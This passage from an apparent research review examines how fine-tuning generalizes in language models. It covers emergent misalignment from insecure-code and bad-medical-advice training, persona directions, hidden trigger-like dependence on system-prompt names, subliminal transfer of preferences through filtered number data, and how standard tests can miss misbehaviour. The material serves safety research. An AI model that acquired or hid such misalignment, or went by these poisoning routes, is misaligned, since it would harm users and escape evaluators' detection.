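| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The average of −0.08 in the middle column combines two strong correlations of opposite sign, which complicates Li and colleagues' conclusion that harmfulness follows distance only after fine-tuning. When Olmo was only instructed to be evil, it misbehaved more on prompts close to the code data, and this trend was about as strong as after fine-tuning on that data. Olmo had learned nothing from the insecure code at that point, so some other property of those prompts must be responsible, and the same property could explain the result after fine-tuning. Gemma is much stronger evidence for the conclusion, because the instruction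 produced the opposite trend and fine-tuning reversed it. Qwen3.5 also supports it, since it showed almost no trend before the harmful training.

These figures are evidence against a persona that a model applies equally to every prompt, but weaker evidence against one that is strongest on prompts like the training data. The same comparison using distances from the medical data would be useful, because open-endedness is a problem there, but Li and colleagues report it only for code.

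### Two distances from the same activations

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two activation vectors, while straight-line distance also depends on their lengths. For Gemma trained on insecure code, harmfulness falls with cosine distance from the training data but rises with straight-line distance.

Li and colleagues traced the disagreement to an unusual property of Gemma's activations. At the layer they used, the activations all point in nearly the same direction (cosines between 0.95 and 0.99), but their lengths vary widely around an average of about 62,000. Straight-line distance from the training data therefore tracks length almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99 across the groups of prompts. Prompts with longer activations also drew more harmful answers (a correlation of 0.75), which made prompts farther from the training data appear more dangerous.

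For Gemma trained on bad medical advice, the two distances agree. Longer activations are again associated with more harmful answers, but this time the prompts with long activations lie close to the training data. Since length predicted harmfulness in the same direction with both sets of training data, this looks like another property of the prompt itself. Li and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

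They prefer the cosine because it isn't affected by length and, in their view, recovers the direction that carries meaning. This is a sensible reason, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the cosine for it before seeing the results. Choosing a distance because it gives the expected trend brings back some of the circularity that measuring in advance was supposed to avoid.

### Topic and type of request

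Two prompts can be similar in topic or in type of request, and the experiments suggest that a model's behaviour follows the type of request more closely.

Li and colleagues rewrote the same training examples in a different format. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements will affect blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says that they rule it out for at least six months. The rewritten version asks the model to complete code that gives the same wrong answer. They also converted into code tasks a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. This dataset can cause emergent misalignment too, although nothing in it is harmful. In the other direction, they turned insecure code into advice about programming. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers in every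 model and dataset they tried, by 52.5 per cent on average.

Distance could explain the results for the medical lessons and the tastes. The test questions are ordinary conversation, and in the model's activations the code versions lie much farther from such questions than the originals do. By the same reasoning, insecure code should cause more misalignment when it is rewritten as advice. Li and colleagues are not clear about whether it did. According to their introduction, the advice format produced more misalignment, but according to the caption to their results, misalignment fell when the format changed in either direction. If it did fall for insecure code rewritten as advice, closeness to the test questions can't be the reason, and the rewriting itself may have made the lessons less effective.

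The changes inside the models also followed format. Researchers can summarize what harmful fine-tuning does to a model with a "misalignment direction", an average difference between activations that is associated with misbehaviour. In one Qwen model, the direction from medical advice was closer to the direction from unpopular tastes, a different subject in the same format (cosine 0.80), than to the direction from the same medical advice written as code (0.46).

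*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* varied topic and type of request separately, crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). The experimenters wrote 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts for each of the twelve combinations, then fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment usually spread to other topics with fairly little loss, but it varied a lot between tasks and was typically highest on the task used in training. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

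Differences in how much room tasks leave for harm can't fully explain this pattern. Summaries may leave less room than advice, but that would lower the rate of misbehaviour on summaries for every model. It wouldn't explain why models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critique did.

A greater difficulty is that changes of topic and changes of task can't be measured in a common unit, and the same was true of the language and topic steps in the grid of invented models. Medicine, finance and sports are all subjects on which people ask for advice and can come to harm. Topic might have mattered more if the topics had been medicine and medieval poetry, and the tasks advice and tutoring.

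The experimenters therefore built an artificial world with ten topics and twelve tasks, where they could set how similar each pair was. A topic was a set of "steps", standing in for ideas, with rules for which step could follow which. A task was a rule for choosing which steps form the answer. Each task had two coherent answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first, and the experimenters arbitrarily labelled the second misaligned. They trained a small language model from scratch on both answers, trained it again to prefer the first, and then fine-tuned it to give the second in a single cell.

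The second kind of answer spread farther to similar topics and similar tasks, with task similarity having the larger effect. Neither answer was harmful, so the meaning of harm played no part. Equal numbers on the two similarity scales may not represent equally large changes, and the experimenters set the similarities when they built the data rather than measuring them inside the model. Still, the result makes it less likely that the pattern in the natural-language data comes from the choice of topics.

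On this evidence, topic labels are a poor way to decide which cases are new. Mukherjee and colleagues' questions about home repair count as out-of-domain for a model trained on medical advice because the topic differs, even though the task is the same. If novelty were defined by task, bad advice about a dead socket would be closer to the training data than a misleading summary of a medical article would be.

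### How training on one value affects others

Most of the experiments so far concern harmful behaviour. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked a similar question about desirable behaviour. They started with the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes to describe how its models should behave. Removing principles that were vague, hard to test in one exchange or near-duplicates of others left 66 values, such as not telling white lies.

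To find out how training on one value affects the rest, they trained a separate copy of a model on each of 49 values. They did this for four models and with two methods, ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The tests consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model has to choose. If a model sides with value $v_2$ in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training on value $v_1$, and in a share $a'$ afterwards, the transfer from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

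$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a,\\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a.\end{cases}$$

A rise from 40 to 70 per cent closes half of the remaining gap to 100 per cent and scores 0.5. A fall from 40 to 30 per cent loses a quarter of the original support and scores −0.25. The scores for each model and method form a table of 49 trained values by 66 tested ones. Because each scenario sets one value against another, the table shows how training changes a model's priorities, but not whether the model would honour a value when nothing competes with it.

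The predictions came from the model's activations before it was trained on any single value. The model wrote answers supporting a value and answers opposing it, and the difference between their average activations represented the value. Liu and colleagues compared these differences by cosine similarity. They chose the layer where adding the difference to the activations changed the model's answers most. This avoids the bias of choosing the layer whose similarities correlated best with the results.

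The best predictions from activations had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the transfer table. Similarity between the written descriptions of the values, as measured by a separate language model, had a correlation of only 0.05, which is too weak to be useful. This comparison probably understates the descriptions' predictive value a little, because Liu and colleagues had removed near-duplicate values from the list, and similar wording would have been the most reliable predictor for those pairs.

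Some of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour, not from looking inside the model. When Liu and colleagues gave the separate language model the supporting and opposing answers instead of the descriptions, it predicted substantially better, though still worse than predictions from activations. People who judge by a value's name how widely it will spread may therefore miss what the model does when it applies the value. They could learn some of this by reading the model's answers.

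A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance in the rankings. No symmetric measure could account for all of it, because training on honesty may do more for tact than training on tact does for honesty. To estimate how much this asymmetry matters, Liu and colleagues correlated each transfer table with a symmetric version of itself. The correlation was 0.89, which means that a symmetric measure could account for at most roughly 79 per cent of the variance. Asymmetry therefore explains only about a quarter of the unexplained 80 per cent. Some of the rest must be noise, because each value appears in only about 340 scenarios on average, but a better measure could still explain much more of the variance.

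Similarity in activations predicted which values would have similar training effects better than human categories did. Liu and colleagues used it to sort 266 values from real conversations into four groups, then checked whether training on values from the same group had similar effects. They scored each grouping by how many standard deviations it beat random groups of the same sizes. The activation-based grouping scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 for one based on psychological theories of human values and 0.95 for one based on written descriptions. The advantage varied across the eight combinations of model and training method, and in one of them the activation-based and theory-based groupings scored almost the same.

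Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of one model on six values each, then inserted into the conversation an earlier reply that violated those values. Models whose six values were more similar in their activations stuck to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relationship with how often models stuck to them.

### From similar activations to similar changes

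Distance between activations can predict behaviour only if training changes the activations of similar prompts in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation pattern lay within the 128 main directions along which the training prompts' activations vary. They then compared how fine-tuning changed the test prompt's activations with how it changed those of the training prompts.

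Test prompts with more overlap changed in more similar ways. At a middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84 per cent of the variance in how similar the changes were, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. This relationship was far stronger than any between distance and individual answers. But the variance explained fell to 26 per cent at the last layer, and to 25 per cent at the middle layer when Zhang and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt instead of taking the last token.

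This experiment measures changes in activations, and a large change needn't produce a harmful answer. A prompt's activations might move in the same direction as those of the training prompts but start too far away to reach the point at which the model misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models and trained only a small set of added weights, so the same relationship may not hold when all the weights change.

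### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

The tangent kernel should predict where a behaviour spreads better than activation distance does, because it measures the effect of training directly. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment by comparing compressed gradients from a model's last four blocks.

They collected clearly harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They then calculated how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples matched the gradients of those answers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example matches better than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model.

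The second figure is impressive, given that the two sets of code look alike and the harmful answers contain no code, but it comes from a model in which the behaviour has already spread. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the calculation with the original models, before fine-tuning, the scores were 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, whose gradients linked the harmful answers slightly more with secure code. Original Qwen models of five sizes scored between 0.507 and 0.590. Nobody could have used these scores to predict that insecure code would cause broad misalignment and secure code would not.

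This seems to conflict with Wang, Liu and colleagues' finding that the kernel's pattern hardly changed when they fine-tuned models on a financial task. Emergent misalignment may involve more feature learning than ordinary fine-tuning does, or the compression may have lost the relevant part of the gradient.

The scores might also have risen without any change in the kernel. Reddy and colleagues use gradients of the training loss, which depend on the model's error on each example as well as on the quantities used to compute the kernel. Training on insecure code makes the model assign it a higher probability, so a secure example now produces a larger error and a gradient that opposes the earlier training. If that training also made harmful answers more likely, the gradients of secure examples would match those of harmful answers less closely.

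The result also depends on which model wrote the harmful answers used in the comparison. With harmful answers from the misaligned Mistral model, the misaligned Qwen model's score fell from 0.604 to 0.247, well below chance. Using the misaligned Qwen model's harmful answers lowered Mistral's score only from 0.865 to 0.832.

### When the test questions are too far away

If misbehaviour fades with distance from the training data, its measured breadth depends on how far the test questions are from that data. Researchers usually choose questions that seem varied to people, without checking that distance using any measure internal to the model.

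A test made up entirely of ordinary questions can miss misalignment altogether. This happened with models that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) retrained on harmless data, which still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training context. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of ordinary questions and 40 per cent of prompts that resemble the training data. The test will report a rate of 1 per cent. If one in twenty of users' prompts resembles the training data, the rate in use will be about 3 per cent, and the test will miss nearly all the harmful answers to those prompts.

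If similarity is measured by topic, a history question laid out like a coding exercise is a new case, so the standard test has understated how broadly the behaviour spreads. If similarity is measured by format, the question may be a case that training already covered, and the test has understated how strong the behaviour is.

Even small changes to familiar questions can alter the result. Zhang and colleagues report harmlessness scores, out of 100, for a Qwen model trained on insecure code. Its answers to eight standard questions from work on emergent misalignment averaged 90.5 when the questions were in plain form and 97.5 when they were in JSON, a format for structured data. Scores for individual plain questions ranged from 78 to 99.

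A test can also overstate breadth. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* observes that earlier tests often varied the topic but kept to a single type of request, such as advice. A model trained on bad advice is then tested on the same task with new topics, where the behaviour spreads most easily.

Testers could reduce both errors by choosing prompts at many distances from the training data and reporting how often the behaviour appears at each distance. Closeness as measured so far is too rough to replace testing, and it poorly predicts what happens when someone rewords a question, but it can show that a set of questions contains nothing near the training data. But testers need the training prompts, or a good guess at them, to calculate these distances, and testers outside the company that built the model often have neither.

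## Does changing the representation change how far a behaviour spreads?

Distances between activations can predict where a behaviour spreads, but this doesn't show that changing the distances would change the spread. For example, the open-ended prompts in the work of Li and colleagues might have drawn harmful answers wherever their activations lay. Ruling this out requires an *intervention*, in which researchers alter the representation, keep the training examples and test questions the same, and see whether the spread changes. Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data as code, but this doesn't isolate the representation because it also changes what the model is taught.

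An intervention that moves two inputs closer together inside a network always disturbs something else. A good experiment therefore includes a control intervention that causes a similar disturbance but should not change how far the behaviour spreads.

### Facts a model can recall but not build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, for example a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model to learn that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel is the crab, without mentioning continents. If the model also answers "crab" for Munich, which the training left out, the lesson has spread from one European city to another.

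They repeated this with 70 relations in eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning each model, they trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations for some places, then tested it on others. Across relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with how well the new lesson later generalized, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the model. The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier's correlation remained 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how often the places or other subjects occur in ordinary text.

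Every model learned all its training examples perfectly. The lessons were therefore equally strong by that measure but spread unequally.

This correlation is not very surprising. A linear classifier would do equally well if every "Europe" in its training data became "crab", so its accuracy measures how far a simple readout would spread the same lesson. Fine-tuning all the weights could have spread it quite differently, but mostly didn't. The fine-tuned models also made mistakes similar to the classifier's. The classifier's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5 per cent of the models' errors, compared with 8.8 per cent after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

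But relations differ in many ways besides how easily a classifier can read them. For example, a town's continent and its population band are different kinds of fact. Mehri and Schütze controlled for several of these differences, but they didn't test the effect of changing a model's representation.

### One lesson for 278 models

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used an artificial world in which they could make such changes. It contains 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities by code numbers and never gave their positions, so a model had to learn something like a map from the statements. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the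 order of the data. After this main training, called *pretraining*, their losses (how badly they predicted the text) were within a 5 per cent band.

Fine-tuning then taught every model a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside the Americas. The test of breadth used questions that mixed the two groups.

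Most models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 89 per cent on new same-group questions. On mixed questions, their best accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Guessing would score 6 per cent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 per cent. Yang and Park count a model as generalizing only if it scores above 20.5 per cent, and 216 of the 278 models did not exceed that threshold.

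Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of how well a model would generalize. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best. The order of the fine-tuning examples mattered much less than the choice of pretrained model. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions.

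Two models could agree on the training cases and disagree elsewhere. Suppose one model has an accurate internal map, while another has the Americas in the right place but the rest of the world turned by 40 degrees. For four cities outside the Americas, the second model still gets the angle between the two lines right, because both lines have turned by the same amount. But if one line is in the Americas and the other is not, its answer is wrong by 40 degrees. The real models' errors are probably less regular, because their pretraining included statements relating cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere.

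Two models can therefore learn the same behaviour from the same examples and do equally well on them, yet differ in how broadly they apply it to new cases. The training examples alone, even when carefully labelled by topic, don't determine how far the behaviour will spread.

The models varied in strength, though. The correlation between accuracy on same-group questions and accuracy on mixed ones was 0.51. Fine-tuning also hid some differences between models. When Yang and Park added a penalty for changing the activations at the fifth of the six layers, same-group accuracy ranged from 10 to 86 per cent, and its correlation with mixed-question accuracy rose to 0.67. Models with poor representations had apparently learned the training task by reshaping them, and many could no longer learn it under the penalty.

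### Supplying a map and copying one

A good map might accompany generalization without causing it. To test this, Yang and Park supplied the map themselves by converting each city's true coordinates into a list of numbers and adding it to the model's activations whenever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 per cent.

In the control, each city received another city's coordinates. The model still had a consistent extra signal for every city, but it gave the wrong location. Accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 17 per cent, although the model answered 87 per cent of same-group questions correctly. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not just from an extra signal.

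This is strong evidence that a correct representation is enough for broad generalization in this task. But these models received coordinates that ordinary models never get, and they relied on them so heavily that they could only guess when the coordinates were removed at test time. To test whether the maps that models form by themselves also matter, Yang and Park copied one model's representation into another.

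They continued the pretraining of a poor model, the recipient, with a penalty for differing from a good model, the teacher:

$$\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{teacher}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the recipient's activations at the fifth layer for the text $x$. They then fine-tuned the recipient on same-group questions and kept the penalty in place. For two recipients, accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 10 per cent to 28 and 27 per cent.

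Yang and Park also trained the same recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text, but this had no such effect. The recipients' predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but accuracy on mixed questions was only 7 per cent. Giving the outputs five times as much weight raised it to about 10 or 11 per cent. Two models can therefore behave almost identically on ordinary text and still respond differently to the same later training.

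It also mattered which model Yang and Park copied the representation from. They used 274 models as teachers for one recipient, and the recipient's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the teacher's accuracy after the teacher was fine-tuned with a penalty for changing its activations. In a smaller comparison, the teacher's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning had no such relationship with the recipient's gain. Ordinary fine-tuning can damage a useful representation, so a model's score afterwards reflects both its original representation and how training changed it.

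For the same reason, copying worked well only if the penalty remained during fine-tuning. Without it, one recipient reached 20 per cent and then fell to 13. The recipients saw the same examples as ordinary models but weren't trained in exactly the same way. A penalty tying a recipient to its own original activations didn't bring that recipient above the threshold for generalizing, so restricting change alone can't explain the gain.

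Copying a teacher model's representation could even connect groups of cities that pretraining had kept apart. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statement relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs on these models passed the threshold for generalizing. Adding the missing statements after pretraining didn't help, as none of 25 runs succeeded. But copying the representation of a teacher that had seen both groups together raised one model's accuracy from 8 to 32 per cent, even though its fine-tuning examples never mixed the groups.

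These experiments show that the representation affects breadth, but they don't identify a metric that measures the effect. Yang and Park tried several summaries of the maps' geometry, including how well a rule for reading coordinates in one group worked in the other. None had a correlation stronger than 0.16 with accuracy on mixed questions. A probe for reading the angle itself from the activations did better, but the tenth of models that scored highest on it included only 7 of the 15 that generalized best.

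### Questions that join two facts

Yang and Park tested copying outside the artificial world using versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, that were pretrained with different random seeds. They taught the models which invented city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They also trained the models to answer which country 240 of these people lived in, then tested them on the other 160. To answer correctly, a model had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

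The weakest of the ten models with 160 million weights scored 22.2 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 25.6 with a penalty for departing from its original activations at the tenth of its 12 layers, and 40.3 when the penalty used a stronger model's activations as the target instead. Yang and Park repeated each condition four times, and every run with the stronger model's activations beat every control run. As before, copying outputs made little difference, even when the two models' next tokens matched more than nine times in ten.

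Copying also worked in Pythia models with 410 million weights, but only at deep layers and with a light penalty. An early attempt at middle layers, with a heavier penalty, scored 28 per cent while its control scored 40. Yang and Park then tried deeper layers and lighter penalties, and at the two deepest layers they tried, copying beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and penalty. They found these settings by searching, and representations at different layers can affect breadth very differently, so the result doesn't mean that copying activations from any layer will work.

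Angles and invented addresses aren't safety behaviours, which may matter because representation might limit the spread of a skill more than the spread of a harmful tendency. To answer a mixed question about angles, a model needs to know how two groups of cities relate, and it may lack that knowledge. But it already knows enough to give either good or bad advice about a dead socket.

The effects of the same harmful training spread further in some models than in others. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently across random seeds in only two of twelve openly available models, and larger models were more susceptible. It also appeared only after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. But the models differ in size as well as representation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much representation matters.

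### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Researchers can also change what a model represents while it learns a harmful behaviour. Yang and Park cite *concept ablation fine-tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025), which removes directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. This can alter how the model generalizes without changing the training examples.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the same kind of operation to emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful training, the model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions associated with recklessness. During fine-tuning on harmful data, Nadaf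 removed these directions from the activations:

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one. If two inputs differ only along those directions, their activations become identical at that layer. The operation therefore changes distances between inputs, but it also prevents later layers from using anything that the removed directions encoded.

Removing the chosen directions reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers on a broad set of questions from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. This control is imperfect, because the random directions may carry much less of the model's activity than the chosen ones.

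The operation also removed the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's score for how well the model had learned the bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The model hadn't learned the lesson and kept it narrow. By this measure it no longer showed the behaviour at all, so the experiment can't show that the directions control breadth separately from strength. (The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the measure of broad misalignment, so a general improvement in the ratings lowers both.)

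Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also removed a persona direction during fine-tuning, using models of two other sizes and a different fine-tuning method. Nadaf reports that broad misalignment fell at both sizes. The effect is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but to show that the directions control only breadth, the narrow behaviour would also have to survive when they are removed.

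The effect also depends on how the representation is changed. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also pushed a model's activations away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing their component along it. Broad misalignment then rose from 24 to 51 per cent, while an equal push in a random direction lowered it. They attribute the rise to training strengthening the persona to counteract the push. The experiment used only one random seed for each condition, so it needs repeating.

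Which direction to remove to reduce misalignment can depend on the training data. When Li and colleagues removed the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell. When they removed a direction from a version of the same base model trained on insecure code, the rate rose.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

*Subliminal learning* is an extreme case of a lesson spreading between subjects that people would call unrelated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to owls, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the owl when asked for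 its favourite animal.

By topic, number sequences and favourite animals could hardly be further apart. Blank and colleagues argue that both depend on the same change inside the model. They measured this change as the average difference in activations between a prompt with the instruction and the same prompt with a neutral one:

$$v = \text{average of } \big(h(\text{instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big),$$

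taken over many number prompts $x$. On their account, the instruction shifts the teacher's activations by roughly $v$, which slightly changes the numbers it chooses. A student with the same original weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift. The shift then affects its answers about animals as well.

Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed $v$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added $v$ to the activations of a teacher with no instruction, the student acquired it. Undoing the learned shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference, so the shift causes much of the spread, though possibly not all.

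Another model may need a different shift to produce the same numbers, and that shift may have nothing to do with owls. For this reason, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that teacher and student must start from the same weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found statistically significant transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights, and even between model families, though it was usually much weaker.

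| Pythia teacher and student | Student runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the target animal. They cover only the runs that beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is smaller still. Changing the student changes all its weights, so this is a less direct test than adding or removing $v$. But it shows that how far a behaviour spreads from the same kind of data depends on the student model.

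Tang and colleagues came closer to holding the training data fixed in one comparison. They took students from different points in one model's pretraining and trained them on the same numbers from one teacher. Students from later in pretraining generally acquired more of the teacher's preference. Since the numbers were the same, the increase must come from changes in the student during pretraining.

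The advantage of a shared model largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its numbers. Those probabilities include ones for animal words, even in text that never mentions animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal words greatly reduced the transfer. This may explain why copying outputs can transmit a preference between different models but didn't transmit Yang and Park's ability to answer mixed questions. A preference for bears shows up in the probability of the word "bear", whereas ordinary text may contain little information about how well a model would later learn about angles.

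Subliminal learning can also be narrow. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when the prompt introduced it as ChatGPT, but in 0.9 per cent when the prompt introduced it as Qwen.

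The words in the system prompt seem to trigger the learned preference. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, Nief and colleagues turned off the fine-tuned weights only where the model processed the word "Qwen", and most of the preference disappeared. The wolf preference had spread from numbers to animals, which are unrelated topics, but it was lost when the name in the system prompt changed. Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, though Tang and colleagues later observed it under full training in a small Pythia model.

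## Does the model supply one metric, and when is a human measure needed instead?

Topic labels poorly predict where a fine-tuned model will misbehave, and copying one model's activations into another can change how far a new skill spreads. Both results suggest measuring similarity with the model's own metric. Nobody would then have to judge whether a case about a dead socket is close to one about a fever, because the distance between them could be measured inside the network.

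A network has no built-in distance between inputs. To compute one from its activations, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position (such as the last token of the prompt, or an average over many tokens) and a formula for comparing two lists of numbers. Gradients can also be used instead of activations. Li and colleagues tried cosine and straight-line distance, each at two token positions, which in a model with 48 layers would make 192 possible metrics. For Gemma trained on insecure code, they used layer 39 to compare different prompts and layer 20 to compare versions of the same prompt.

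These choices matter because the metrics don't all agree. For this Gemma model, switching from cosine to straight-line distance reversed the relationship between distance and harmfulness.

### Networks that give the same answers but learn differently

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the next layer adds them to produce the output. The training examples have average activations of (1, 1), and two test inputs have activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both test inputs have a cosine of 0.71 with the training average, so they are equally close to it.

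Suppose we now multiply the weights leading into the first activation by 10 and divide the weight leading out of it by 10. Every output stays the same. But the training average is now (10, 1) and the test inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosines become 0.995 and 0.10, which makes the first test input look almost identical to the training data and the second almost unrelated to it.

If only the network's current answers mattered, there would be no reason to prefer either pair of cosines. But breadth depends on what the network learns from further training, and rescaling changes that too, because it changes the tangent kernel. Suppose the inputs are themselves pairs of numbers, which the original layer simply copies, and training can adjust the weights on both sides of the layer. The kernels for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are

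$$K_{\text{original}} = 3\,x_1x_1' + 3\,x_2x_2', \qquad K_{\text{rescaled}} = 101.01\,x_1x_1' + 2.01\,x_2x_2'.$$

After a small training step on (1, 1), the original network's output on each test input moves half as far as its output on the training example. In the rescaled network, the output moves 98 per cent as far on the first test input and 2 per cent as far on the second. The new cosines therefore rank the test inputs correctly. Unlike Miller's two weather vocabularies, which described the same weather, these are two different networks that happen to give the same answers before further training.

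A researcher could instead multiply only the recorded values of the first activation by 10, without changing the network. The cosines would change in the same way, but the network would learn exactly as before. Rescaling the recorded values amounts to choosing a different inner product, and the network's current answers give no reason to prefer one inner product over another.

A metric meant to predict learning depends on the training method as well as the model. Adam, a common method for training language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If only the two outgoing weights of the rescaled network can change, a plain gradient step on (1, 1) changes the outputs for the two test inputs by 99 and 1 per cent as much as the output for the training example. For Adam's first step, the figures are 91 and 9 per cent.

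Language models have less freedom of this kind than the example suggests, because most contain *normalization layers*, which rescale each list of activations to a standard size. Suppose one of these layers rescales the two activations so that their squares average 1. It turns both (1, 0) and (10, 0) into (1.41, 0), so the first activation's outgoing weight has to stay the same to preserve the first test input's output. The second test input fixes the other outgoing weight in the same way. But with both weights unchanged, the output for the training example falls from 2 to 1.55, so no choice of outgoing weights preserves all three outputs.

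Normalization doesn't remove the freedom everywhere. Normalization layers usually multiply each activation by a learned factor after normalizing, and the next layer can undo any change to that factor, so cosines measured after this multiplication can still change without changing the outputs.

### When cosines are arbitrary

The same problem occurs in recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models that describe each user and each item by a list of numbers and predict the user's choices from the inner product of the two lists. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two tables of numbers that the model learns. For any diagonal table $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

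$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{\top} = AB^{\top},$$

so stretching the columns of one table and shrinking those of the other leaves every prediction unchanged. If training penalizes only the size of the product $AB^{\top}$, it gives no reason to prefer one scaling over another. In the extreme case where each list has as many entries as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Each item is then similar only to itself, although the recommendations are the same as before.

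Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items belonging to five groups. Three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different cosines between the items. Penalizing the two tables separately, which resembles a common practice in deep learning, leaves only one solution apart from rotations. Rotations don't affect cosines, so the cosines are then well defined, but Steck and colleagues note that they still may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, although their proofs cover only linear models.

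Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the fault lies in training a model on inner products and then comparing its items by cosine. If training requires every item's list to have length one, rescaling generally breaks that requirement, so it is no longer available. (The proof overlooks some special cases. Stretching one axis and shrinking the other can keep (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length one while raising their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items this becomes impossible.)

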